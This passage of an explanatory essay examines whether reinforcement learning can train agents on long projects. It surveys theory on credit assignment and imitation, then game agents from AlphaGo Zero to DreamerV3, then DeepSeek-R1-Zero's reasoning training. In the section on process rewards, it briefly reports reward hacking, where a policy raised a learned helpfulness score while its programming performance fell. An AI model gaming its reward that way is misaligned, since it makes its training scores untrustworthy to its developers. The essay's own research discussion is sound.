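Nobody can check whether the migration satisfies Chen and colleagues' conditions, and their general algorithm involves an optimisation that is impractical for a large network. But the theorem does refute the claim that final scores are hopeless in principle for long tasks.

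### Value functions and their errors

A *value function* is a learned estimate of how well a project will end, given everything that has happened so far. It reduces the noise because each step can be judged by how much the estimate changes. If the estimated chance of success is 40% before the agent tests the copy on a sample and 70% after, the test gets 30 points of credit, whatever goes wrong in the remaining weeks.

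The program could train these estimates on final results, but they would pick up much of the same noise. The usual alternative is to train each estimate to match the one a step later, so that only the last is compared with a real result. Seohong Park, a reinforcement learning researcher, argues in the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that this method breaks down over long tasks because errors in the estimates accumulate. If each estimate is 0.02 percentage points too high relative to the next, the first estimate in a 1,000-step project is 20 points too high. The errors also tend to be too high rather than random. Q-learning, the most common method of this type, trains each estimate to match the highest estimate among the possible next actions, and that estimate is often the highest because the program overrates the action.

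Park and colleagues tested this on simulated robot tasks and puzzles that take more than 1,000 steps. They used up to a thousand times the usual amount of data and made sure it contained what was needed to solve the tasks. No standard method solved all the tasks, and larger models and longer training didn't help. Only shortening the chain of estimates helped, for example by comparing each estimate with one several steps later. Park thinks such fixes reduce the problem by a constant factor but don't remove it.

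This is a weaker objection to training agents on long projects than it may seem. Policy gradient methods suffer much less from this bias, as Park notes, though they have more variance. GRPO uses no value function at all. But the argument does limit one of the main remedies for that variance, and the experiments show that good coverage in the data is not enough if the method handles long chains badly. (Researchers have other ways to assign credit in language-model agents, which belong with the experiments on those agents.)

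### What a good starting policy changes

Reinforcement learning often works on problems where the worst-case bounds are astronomical. In the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst case is about 10²⁵ actions, yet two standard methods needed fewer than 1.5 million. Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by analysing a simple algorithm. At each point it tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, finishes each sequence with m rollouts of some starting policy, and takes the first action of whichever sequence did best on average. With A actions and T steps, the total cost is

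T² × Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A(m).

The *effective horizon* is the value of H for the best choice of k and m. If the starting policy's rollouts already indicate the best next action, k can be 1 and H can be far smaller than T. For Freeway, the effective horizon is at most 10.2.

"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" computes the effective horizon for 155 games and puzzles of 10 to 200 steps. In 104 of them, the action with the best average result under purely random play was always optimal. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, solved 80 of those 104 within five million steps, but only 15 of the other 51. When PPO started from pre-trained policies, some learned from human data and others transferred from similar environments, the effective horizon predicted how much the pre-training helped. The formula depends only on the results of the policy's rollouts, regardless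 of whether the policy was learned from human data.

Suppose that in the migration, a starting policy finishes the project 10% of the time after choosing to write to both databases, and 1% of the time after choosing the weekend copy. A hundred rollouts of each would show which choice is better, even though the agent handles all the later steps badly. But the theorem covers only deterministic environments, in which an agent can return to any point by repeating its earlier actions. Customers keep placing orders during a migration, so repeating the first two weeks of work would not reproduce the same state. The games also offered only 3 to 18 actions, far fewer than the commands an agent might type.

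Two theorems about language models show more exactly how the number of attempts needed depends on the starting policy. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) considers answers of N tokens, each chosen from k possibilities. If the base model gives the right answer a probability α, the number of scored attempts needed grows as 1/α. If the base model does no better than chance, the number can grow as kᴺ, and the paper proves that no other method with the same information avoids this in the worst case. A grader that checks after every token whether the answer is still right reduces the number to about N × k. With k = 2 and N = 20, that means about 40 attempts instead of about a million, as in the q^K example. The theorems assume that each question has a single right answer and that training adjusts only the last layer of the network. A migration is easier than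 this problem because it can succeed in many ways, but no available grader could judge after every command whether the migration was still on course.

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) distinguish how much computation a learner needs from how many scores it needs. They measure coverage by the largest ratio, over responses, of the best policy's probability to the base model's. If a base model makes each of 20 right decisions half the time, and the best policy always makes them, the ratio is 2²⁰. Any learner that doesn't score a large share of all possible responses needs computation at least proportional to this ratio, up to a ceiling set by other features of the problem. It can still need few scores, because it can generate many responses and have only the informative ones scored.

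That result helps less with a long project, where producing a trajectory takes more work than scoring it. Foster and colleagues treat a response as text that the model can write on its own, but the agent has to do the migration to produce one trajectory of it, since the databases determine what it sees next. Their other result is more useful here. If the learner can go back to earlier points, and the best policy has a suitably simple form, the work required depends on coverage at each step, which in the example is a ratio of 2 instead of a million. They present this as a proof of concept, and it again assumes that training changes only the last layer.

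Good coverage can also disappear during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem where the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Basic policy gradient training first makes a decent but inferior answer more likely, and the probability of the best answer falls almost to zero even as the average reward keeps rising. The number of updates needed to recover grows exponentially as the developer requires a result closer to the best. A penalty for moving away from the base model doesn't prevent this, but repeatedly replacing the base model in that penalty with the latest version of the policy does. In the migration, an agent that earned partial credit for a weekend copy with a long outage might come to favor that approach so strongly that it never tried writing to both databases. An agent trained first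 on recordings would face the same risk.

### Errors in imitation

Recordings would provide coverage through imitation, but Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that an imitator's losses can grow with the square of a project's length. Suppose an imitator makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, and a mistake takes it into situations that the recordings don't contain, where it does everything wrong until the end. The expected number of wrong steps in a project of H steps is then about εH²/2. With one mistake per 10,000 steps, that is half a step in a project of 100 steps and about 50 steps, a hundred times as many, in a project of 1,000.

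If mistakes are recoverable, an expert can prevent much of this by correcting the agent in situations it has reached itself, as in a method called DAgger. For the migration, an engineer would have to watch the agent work for four weeks, because a recording made in advance can't provide these corrections.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the square of the length is often avoidable with recordings alone. They analyse the training objective of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

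8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recordings, R is the largest total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the network could represent, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The length H does not appear. The older argument starts from the error at a single step and multiplies it up. The new one bounds the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in the trajectory, and such a departure can't cost more than the whole reward. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with agents trained by reinforcement learning as the experts, longer tasks didn't increase the shortfall.

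The migration meets some of the result's conditions. With a success-or-failure reward, R is 1, and the same network makes the decisions at every step. Foster and colleagues also assume that the network can represent the expert's policy. That condition is harder to meet, because the engineers act partly on things that no recording contains, like a conversation last year about which reports finance cares about. Engineers also differ from one another and from day to day. For experts who vary, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recordings, so ten times as many recordings cut it only to about a third. If rewards come at every step, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length.

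In this bound, n is the number of whole projects recorded. A company with ten recorded migrations has n = 10, however long they are, and with a large network the bound then guarantees nothing. The more serious worry about recordings is therefore how many it takes to cover the ways a project can go. The claim that imitation always breaks down over long tasks is a poor argument against them.

### Coverage without recordings

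A model can also get coverage of long tasks by training on shorter ones. Motwani and colleagues prove that a curriculum of gradually longer chains of problems reduces the number of training samples needed from exponential in the chain length to polynomial, using only a score for the final answer. In their experiments, training on chains of up to three problems raised the success rate on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, before the model had trained on any chains of four. Training only on the longest chains did not improve performance on long chains. The curriculum suits projects that developers can build up from pieces, but it does not address mistakes that matter only in the full project.

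Worst-case theory also rules out a general guarantee that a few recordings will make exploration feasible. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in their setting, there are some problems where no method of learning from correct answers achieves better than chance coverage of the hardest questions until it has almost enough answers to solve the problem by imitation alone. If real tasks were like that, a warm start from a few recordings wouldn't help with the hardest questions, and one from enough recordings to help would leave little need for reinforcement learning. The result probably has little bearing on real base models, because they begin with a great deal of relevant knowledge.

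The theorems require the starting policy to give successful trajectories, or at least the right next steps, a probability that is not too small. That probability can come from any source, so it need not come from recordings of people. For a project like the migration, we would need to measure how often a current model succeeds when it has not been trained on recordings of such projects.

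## Game-playing agents trained with and without human games

Games are the only domain in which researchers have trained agents for the same long task both with recordings of people and with no human data. The comparison is less clean for language models because every base model has already learned from human text. Most of the game experiments date from 2017 to 2022, and their networks were tiny by current standards (AlphaStar, which played StarCraft, had 139 million parameters). But the experiments still show what developers had to provide when they left out human games.

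### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's first AlphaGo programs imitated the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. One of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. The next year DeepMind left out the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the resulting program, AlphaGo Zero. Its network starts with random weights. For any position, it outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Training then repeats this loop:

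1. To choose a move, the program runs a *tree search*. It explores 1,600 possible continuations from the current position, looking more often at moves to which the network gives a high probability or which have turned out well so far. It uses v to judge the positions it reaches. All this takes about 0.4 seconds.
2. The program counts how often the search went through each move and converts the counts into a new set of probabilities, π. It picks its move according to π.
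3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules give the winner, z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move.
4. The training program adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z in every position of the game. It minimises (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), plus a small penalty on large weights.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.

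Because the search looks ahead, π usually favours much stronger moves than p does, and the network learns to pick those moves without looking ahead. The improved network then makes the next search stronger still. This resembles on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is the same network using search. The trained network was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

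This also avoids most of the credit assignment problem, because the search gives each move its own target. A good move in a lost game can still become more likely, unlike in GRPO.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that program 100 games to 0. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, but later played previously unknown variations more often. It was slow to learn "ladders", a type of capture that human beginners pick up almost at once.

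For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. This network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, despite being worse at predicting human moves. Self-play can therefore beat pure imitation. But the imitation network got no reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show whether starting from human games helps or hurts an agent that then learns by self-play.

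AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11. Master also relied on hand-designed inputs, so we can't attribute the whole margin to the human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0, so starting from human games did not stop it from surpassing the people it had imitated. In Go, human games seem to have given a head start of about a day but made no lasting difference. DeepMind's AlphaZero soon mastered chess and shogi without human games, using nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero.

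### The conditions AlphaZero relied on

The method needed several things that Go, chess and shogi all provide:

- Exact rules. The search works because the program can compute precisely which position follows any move.
- Free restarts. The search goes back to the current position 1,600 times per move, and a lost game costs nothing except computing time.
- Fast play. AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games in three days come to about 19 games per second.
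- An unambiguous winner. Even in Go this took some care. Silver and colleagues trained with a scoring rule made for computers, because the rules people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries.
- An opponent of equal strength. Self-play keeps the pass rate near 50%, so each result carries nearly a full bit.

Silver and colleagues state that anyone applying the method to another game would have to replace its perfect knowledge of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) showed that the search can work without the exact rules. Their program, MuZero, searched with a model of the game that it had learned from playing, and matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi. The database migration lacks most of the conditions on the list, but the games that researchers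 turned to next also lack them to varying degrees.

### StarCraft with and without human replays

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, constructs buildings, raises an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Players see only what is near their own units, so a program can't search ahead through exact positions as AlphaGo Zero did. Self-play is also less reliable than in Go, because strategies can form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

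AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, used human data throughout its training. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained a network to imitate 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players. This imitator was better than 84% of ranked human players. They then trained the agent for 44 days by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning. This training also penalised the agent whenever its action probabilities differed from the imitator's. In some games, it rewarded the agent for following a summary of the strategy in a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings. The final agent was better than 99.8% of ranked human players.

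Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of the agent without these uses of human data to measure how much each contributed. The ratings below are on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0, so they cannot be compared with the Go ratings.

| Agent | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| The game's "very easy" bot | 418 |
| The game's "elite" bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
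| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategy summaries as well | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was far weaker than the easiest opponent in the game, which is the best evidence from games that recordings are essential. But a human start without the penalty gained only 84 points over imitation, and adding the penalty gained another 380. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that has learned to fight with ground units gets worse when it first tries aircraft, so it stops trying them. The penalty keeps the agent trying such options. If this is right, a warm start is one of the less valuable uses of recordings, and developers should keep using recordings during reinforcement learning. The theorems on policy gradients similarly showed that good coverage can disappear during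 training.

The test was small. It used one map and one match-up between the game's three races, and it limited each agent to 10¹⁰ steps, which would take a little over two days at the speed of the 44-day full run. The agent without human data started with a random network, received a reward only at the end of the game, and had no special method for exploring. The result shows that plain reinforcement learning fails at StarCraft within that budget. A language model trained on strategy guides would start from a much better position.

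Agents may also need far fewer recordings than AlphaStar had. Vinyals and colleagues wrote that imitation in AlphaStar needs many human demonstrations. Wang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *SCC*, tested this with StarCraft Commander, an agent from the Beijing company inspir.ai. They trained three versions to imitate human play, using 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 recorded games. At their best, all three won slightly more than 70% of games against the elite bot. The version trained on the fewest recordings got worse quickly after its peak, probably because it began to memorise them. The largest set became more useful when the training program used more games for each update.

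The quality of the recordings mattered more. An imitator trained on about 17,000 games by stronger players won 85% of its matches, roughly ten points more than one trained on a similar number of ordinary games. Careful training on the full set, followed by training on 3,458 games that strong players had won, raised the win rate to 97%. On the map used for training, reinforcement learning then increased the win rate against a bot that cheats from 29% to 100%, and the agent went on to beat two professional players 2–0 each.

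A few thousand recordings is a modest number for ten-minute games, but 4,638 recordings of projects like the migration would take more than 1,100 working years. An agent built on a base model might need fewer, because Wang and colleagues' imitators had to learn everything about the game from the recordings.

### Dota 2 and rewards that people designed

OpenAI reached a comparable level in another complex game without imitating human games. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight for about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's agent takes some 20,000 actions in that time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how this agent, OpenAI Five, trained by playing its latest version in 80% of games and older versions in the rest. After ten months it beat the world champions 2–0, and it then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. It could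 play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

The developers put their knowledge of the game into the rewards. The agent earned 5 points for winning, but it also earned points for gold, experience and damage to enemy towers, and lost a point when its hero died. Team members wrote this list of about twenty rewards and penalties at the start, from their own familiarity with Dota, and changed it little afterwards. They also wrote scripts that decided which items to buy and which abilities to improve. The program used statistics from human games only to vary the items during training.

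Some of this help may have been unnecessary. The developers noticed that the five heroes tended to stay together in one part of the map, which brought quick rewards but lost resources elsewhere, so they added a penalty for heroes that left their assigned areas. A later test suggested that the agent would have learned about as well without the penalty.

Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which they rewarded an agent only for winning or losing. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The agent reached 155, compared with about 105 for a scripted bot that can defeat beginners and 254 for the version that beat the world champions. An agent with intermediate rewards learned much faster, although it also weighed rewards over a shorter period (about three minutes instead of an hour). Still,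 the agent without them learned competent play from a random start, with only one result per game after thousands of actions. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that training can't spread credit over so many steps.

Training without human games worked in Dota 2 but failed for AlphaStar, perhaps partly because Dota 2 is easier to win by accident. Computer-controlled soldiers march towards the enemy base whatever the heroes do, and scripts handled the purchases. In StarCraft, a player has to build an army first, and two agents that act at random may never defeat each other. The training program scored a draw as zero, so agents would learn little from such games. Go always produces a winner, even between two programs that play at random. An equal opponent therefore keeps the pass rate near 50% only if weak players can finish the game.

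The length of the games caused a separate problem. At first, the system waited for each game to end before training on it, which could take two hours. By then the policy had gone through thousands of updates, and the old data were often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines that ran the games sent about 30 seconds of play at a time. A value function estimated how well each piece had gone, so training didn't have to wait for the result. If an agent worked on month-long projects, its developer would have to leave the policy unchanged for a month, learn from outdated attempts, or rely on estimates made before the project ended.

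### Minecraft with video, and then without it

Minecraft has no opponent to keep the pass rate near 50%. Players dig and build in a randomly generated world, and researchers have often tested agents on finding a diamond, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. The player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to get stone for a better one, and work up to a furnace and iron tools.

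In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to play Minecraft by imitating people in 70,000 hours of online video. The videos don't show the players' key presses and mouse movements, so the researchers paid contractors to play while a program recorded these along with the screen. They used about 2,000 hours of this play to train a model to infer actions from video, and that model labelled the online videos for the policy to imitate. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of contractors' play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough for the labelling.

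The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with a reward for each item along the way. The agent that started from a random network got almost no reward and never learned to collect wood reliably. It controlled the game through a keyboard and mouse 20 times a second, and cutting a log requires holding the attack button for 60 steps in a row. An agent that has a 50% chance of pressing the button at each step will succeed about once in 10¹⁸ tries.

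The agent that started from the video policy mined iron ore and built furnaces but never smelted iron, probably because the video policy gave smelting too low a probability even when the agent had the materials. Training the policy further to imitate videos about the early game solved this. After reinforcement learning, the agent found diamonds in almost 20% of episodes and made the pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 15% and 12% for people given the same goal.

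The penalty for departing from the imitated policy was again essential. Without it, the agent got stuck after making a crafting table. Baker and colleagues think the agent forgot later skills while learning to chop wood, before it had any chance to use them. An agent trained on recordings of a long project could likewise forget what they showed about the fourth week while it was still practising the first.

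The next year, an agent found diamonds without any human data. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent, DreamerV3. *Nature* published the paper in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. DreamerV3 learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get after each action. The policy then practises on sequences generated by the world model, not in the real game. Each sequence is only 16 steps long, and a value function estimates the reward after that.

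With a world model, the agent can learn even when it earns no reward, because every failed attempt still shows how the game responds. Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks by removing parts of the training signal, and found that DreamerV3 depended more on predicting what it would see than on predicting rewards. This supports the earlier suggestion that an agent's own failures can provide a lot of training data.

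All the DreamerV3 agents trained in Minecraft discovered diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time. Several other strong methods got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond. Each DreamerV3 agent trained for nine days on one GPU, whereas Baker and colleagues used 720 GPUs for nine days.

However, the two projects solved different tasks. DreamerV3 crafted items with single commands, while the video-trained agent had to drag them around a menu with the mouse. Hafner and colleagues also made blocks easier to break, because an agent that picks actions at random has trouble holding a key down. Their agents got a reward for each of 12 items, had 30 minutes per episode, and did not have to make the pickaxe. Much of what the video-trained agent learned from humans may have been how to use the mouse and keyboard, which matters less with simpler controls. An agent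 that already knows how to type commands would need less of that help.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) later trained an agent, Dreamer 4, entirely on recorded play. Dreamer 4 learned a world model from the recordings and then practised inside that model. It found diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training, and it used 100 times less data than the video-trained agent. So recordings can also replace a simulator when an agent can't practise in the real environment. This use of recordings could matter more for long projects than imitation does, if a world model can predict colleagues and customers as well as it predicts Minecraft.

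### Montezuma's Revenge and a search that replaced the demonstration

Salimans and Chen's agent for Montezuma's Revenge needed one human recording, which gave it a series of points to start from. Go-Explore, the method in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), found such points without a person. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached, with a saved copy of the game at each. It restores one of these copies, usually from a place it has seldom visited, and takes random actions from there. It updates the archive when it reaches a new place, or a known place with a better score.

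The best sequences from this search then served as demonstrations for Salimans and Chen's training method. The resulting agents averaged about 43,000 points, compared with 74,500 for the agent trained on the human demonstration. Adding hand-written information to the archive, such as the room number and the keys held, raised the average above 650,000.

Go-Explore applies the efficient way of solving combination locks by treating each new place as a sign of progress. It recognises places by shrinking the screen image until similar screens look identical. This works in a game with fixed rooms, but not for the migration, where the logs and files keep changing. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns to travel back to earlier places instead of using saved copies, but it still needs many attempts at the game.

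### Diplomacy and the habits of human players

In all these games, an agent could in principle learn to win without knowing how people play. Diplomacy is different because nobody can win it without some cooperation. Seven players control the powers of Europe before the First World War, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. In the version researchers usually study, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

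Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, although a player can have more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn. In a two-player version, DORA was better than the best humans. In the full seven-player game, it became strong among copies of itself, but its style of play was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. With seven players, there can be several stable ways to play, each of which works only if the other players follow it too. Self-play found one of them, but provided no information about which one people use.

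The group's next agent, Diplodocus, learned by self-play with a penalty for departing from a model that imitated human players. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of it achieved higher average scores than every human who had played more than two games. AlphaStar's penalty had the same form, but it helped the agent explore StarCraft, and a better exploration method might have replaced it. In Diplomacy, the penalty gave the agent information about what other people would do, which it could not have learned by playing against itself.

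Long projects often depend on such habits. An agent can't work out from rules how a finance department likes to hear about a delay, or what a colleague means by "nearly done". It needs some human data to learn these things, but not necessarily recordings of whole projects. Emails might be enough, and so might working with the people concerned.

### What took the place of human data

Most agents that succeeded without human data had other help that made early progress more likely. This help differed from game to game, and some of it, such as the rewards in Dota 2, required people who already knew how to play.

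| Agent trained without imitating people | What developers provided instead | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | A tree search that used the exact rules, and an equal opponent | Beat the program that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0 |
| AlphaStar without human data | Only self-play and a reward for winning | Weaker than the "very easy" bot |
| OpenAI Five | About twenty hand-designed rewards, scripts for some decisions, and self-play | Beat the world champions |
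| DreamerV3 | Rewards for 12 items, a learned world model and simpler controls | Found diamonds in every run |
| Go-Explore | Saved copies of the game and an archive of places reached | About 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge |
| DORA | Self-play and a search over all players' possible orders | Superhuman with two players, but a poor fit with human-like agents in the full game |

Of these tests, only AlphaStar's changed the human data and kept the rest of the training the same. It is also the only one that removed the recordings without replacing them. The fairest test would give one agent human games and another the best available substitute, with equal computing power and the same controls. None of these projects ran that test on a game as complex as StarCraft.

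## Reasoning models trained without human-written reasoning

The nearest equivalent of AlphaGo Zero among language models is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It learned to reason at length about hard mathematics problems, although DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights, it started from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The implications for long projects depend on how much of its skill came from that text.

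### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a training loop with a very simple reward:

1. The program puts a question into a fixed template, which tells the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The template gives no advice on how to reason.
2. The model makes 16 attempts at the question, each up to 32,768 tokens long.
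3. A grader that follows fixed rules scores each attempt. In mathematics it compares the final answer with the correct one, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. It also gives a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places, but it never judges the reasoning itself.
4. GRPO compares the 16 scores and makes the better attempts more likely.

The program also penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy, and every 400 steps it replaced that copy with the latest version of the model. (Huang, Jiang and colleagues' theorems recommend the same remedy against good answers that disappear during training.)

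During training, the share of problems from the 2024 AIME competition that R1-Zero solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer, into the thousands of tokens. When the developers doubled the length limit at step 8,200, both length and accuracy jumped. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the longer preprint of the same work, reports that words such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" hardly appeared at first and became frequent only after step 8,000.

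The starting figure of 15.6% is as important as the final one. At that pass rate, 16 attempts at a question will include at least one success 93% of the time, so the training program usually has something to reinforce. Some questions were much harder than average, but R1-Zero's training never ran into the problem people worry about with month-long projects, where nearly every group of attempts fails completely.

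### What the added examples did for R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore trained DeepSeek-R1, the version it meant people to use, on a few thousand examples before starting reinforcement learning. According to the preprint, the motive was mainly to improve user experience.

These examples began as solutions generated by R1-Zero. It produced several for each problem, and the developers kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, another model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the base model again on about 800,000 examples, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

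| Stage | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | AIME 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 46.6 | 77.9 | 88.1 | 50.0 |
| Base model after the warm start | 71.7 | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 72.0 | 74.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| Final R1 | 83.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 65.9 |

The final R1 followed instructions and wrote programs much better than R1-Zero, but it was hardly better on AIME and worse on the Chinese olympiad. In mathematics, at least, the examples don't seem to have given R1 any ability that R1-Zero couldn't develop without them. The comparison is loose because the two models also differ in several later stages of training.

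The second row also fits the earlier finding that passing on a skill takes far fewer resources than discovering it. A few thousand edited examples took the base model most of the way from 15.6% to R1-Zero's score on AIME. DeepSeek found something similar with a smaller, 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and 72.6% after imitating the 800,000 examples instead.

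### Why process rewards and tree search failed

According to the preprint, DeepSeek also tried two of the remedies for late rewards and gave them up. With process rewards, the developers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning, and harder to tell whether a step was right. Automatic labels were often poor, and human labels were too expensive to produce in bulk. Using a model trained to score steps can also lead to *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its score without doing the task better. DeepSeek saw this with a learned reward for helpfulness, which kept rising while performance in programming contests fell.

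For tree search, the developers had the model divide its answer into parts so that the program could explore different continuations of each part, as AlphaGo Zero explores moves. A text has vastly more possible continuations than a chess position, so the developers limited how many the search could try from each point. The search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. It also needed a value function to judge unfinished answers, and the developers could not train one that was accurate enough. This was difficult partly because a model that reflects on its work may later reverse what it has written, so it is hard to tell from the first half of an answer how it will end.

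DeepSeek doesn't conclude that either method is hopeless. The migration may suit process rewards better than mathematical reasoning does, because a program can more easily check whether two tables contain the same orders than whether a line of argument is promising.

Another limitation is more worrying for long projects. Guo and colleagues write that they used little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long. R1 solved 49.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same base without the long reasoning. On AIME, where checking an answer means comparing two numbers, R1 scored 79.8% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2%. For tasks with no reliable grader, such as writing, DeepSeek used human annotation and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

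### What the base model's text contained

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports the company's view that the model learned strategies such as checking its work without following tactics prescribed by people. That accurately describes the reinforcement learning, but the base model had already encountered human reasoning in its training data, which included web pages and e-books containing proofs, forum answers and discussions of code. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that these sources exposed the base model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". According to the preprint, this is why the base model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

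Some of the reasoning may also have come from other models. DeepSeek states that it did not deliberately add any model-written text, but that some of the web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. To test whether this mattered, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps, it solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems and 18.1% of the 2025 ones, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version solved 7.9% and 4.6%. So a model can learn to reason better by reinforcement learning without having seen a reasoning model's output. The test doesn't rule out help from worked solutions by people or earlier models, and a model specialised in mathematics has presumably seen a great many.

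The base model mattered in other ways too. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models of 32 billion parameters and more did improve, and the preprint attributes the difference to capacity. But Qwen2-Math-7B did learn, even though it was the same size as the smaller model that failed, so the text a model has trained on probably matters as well as its size.

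### Habits that one model had and another lacked

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled experiment on what the text might have supplied, described in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They trained two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

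Before any of this training, Qwen checked intermediate results and abandoned approaches that weren't working much more often than Llama did. It also set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Llama failed to improve because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that appears in successful attempts.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama briefly on solutions that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written to display these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen or better. Two further experiments narrowed down the cause:

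- When the examples contained only filler text of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%. Having more room to write was not enough.
- When the examples showed the habits but every answer was wrong, Llama did as well as with correct examples.

The second result is surprising. Llama lacked a way of working, and a demonstration could provide it even if the demonstrated work failed. If the same is true of long projects, a recording of a failed migration might be nearly as useful for a warm start as a recording of a successful one.

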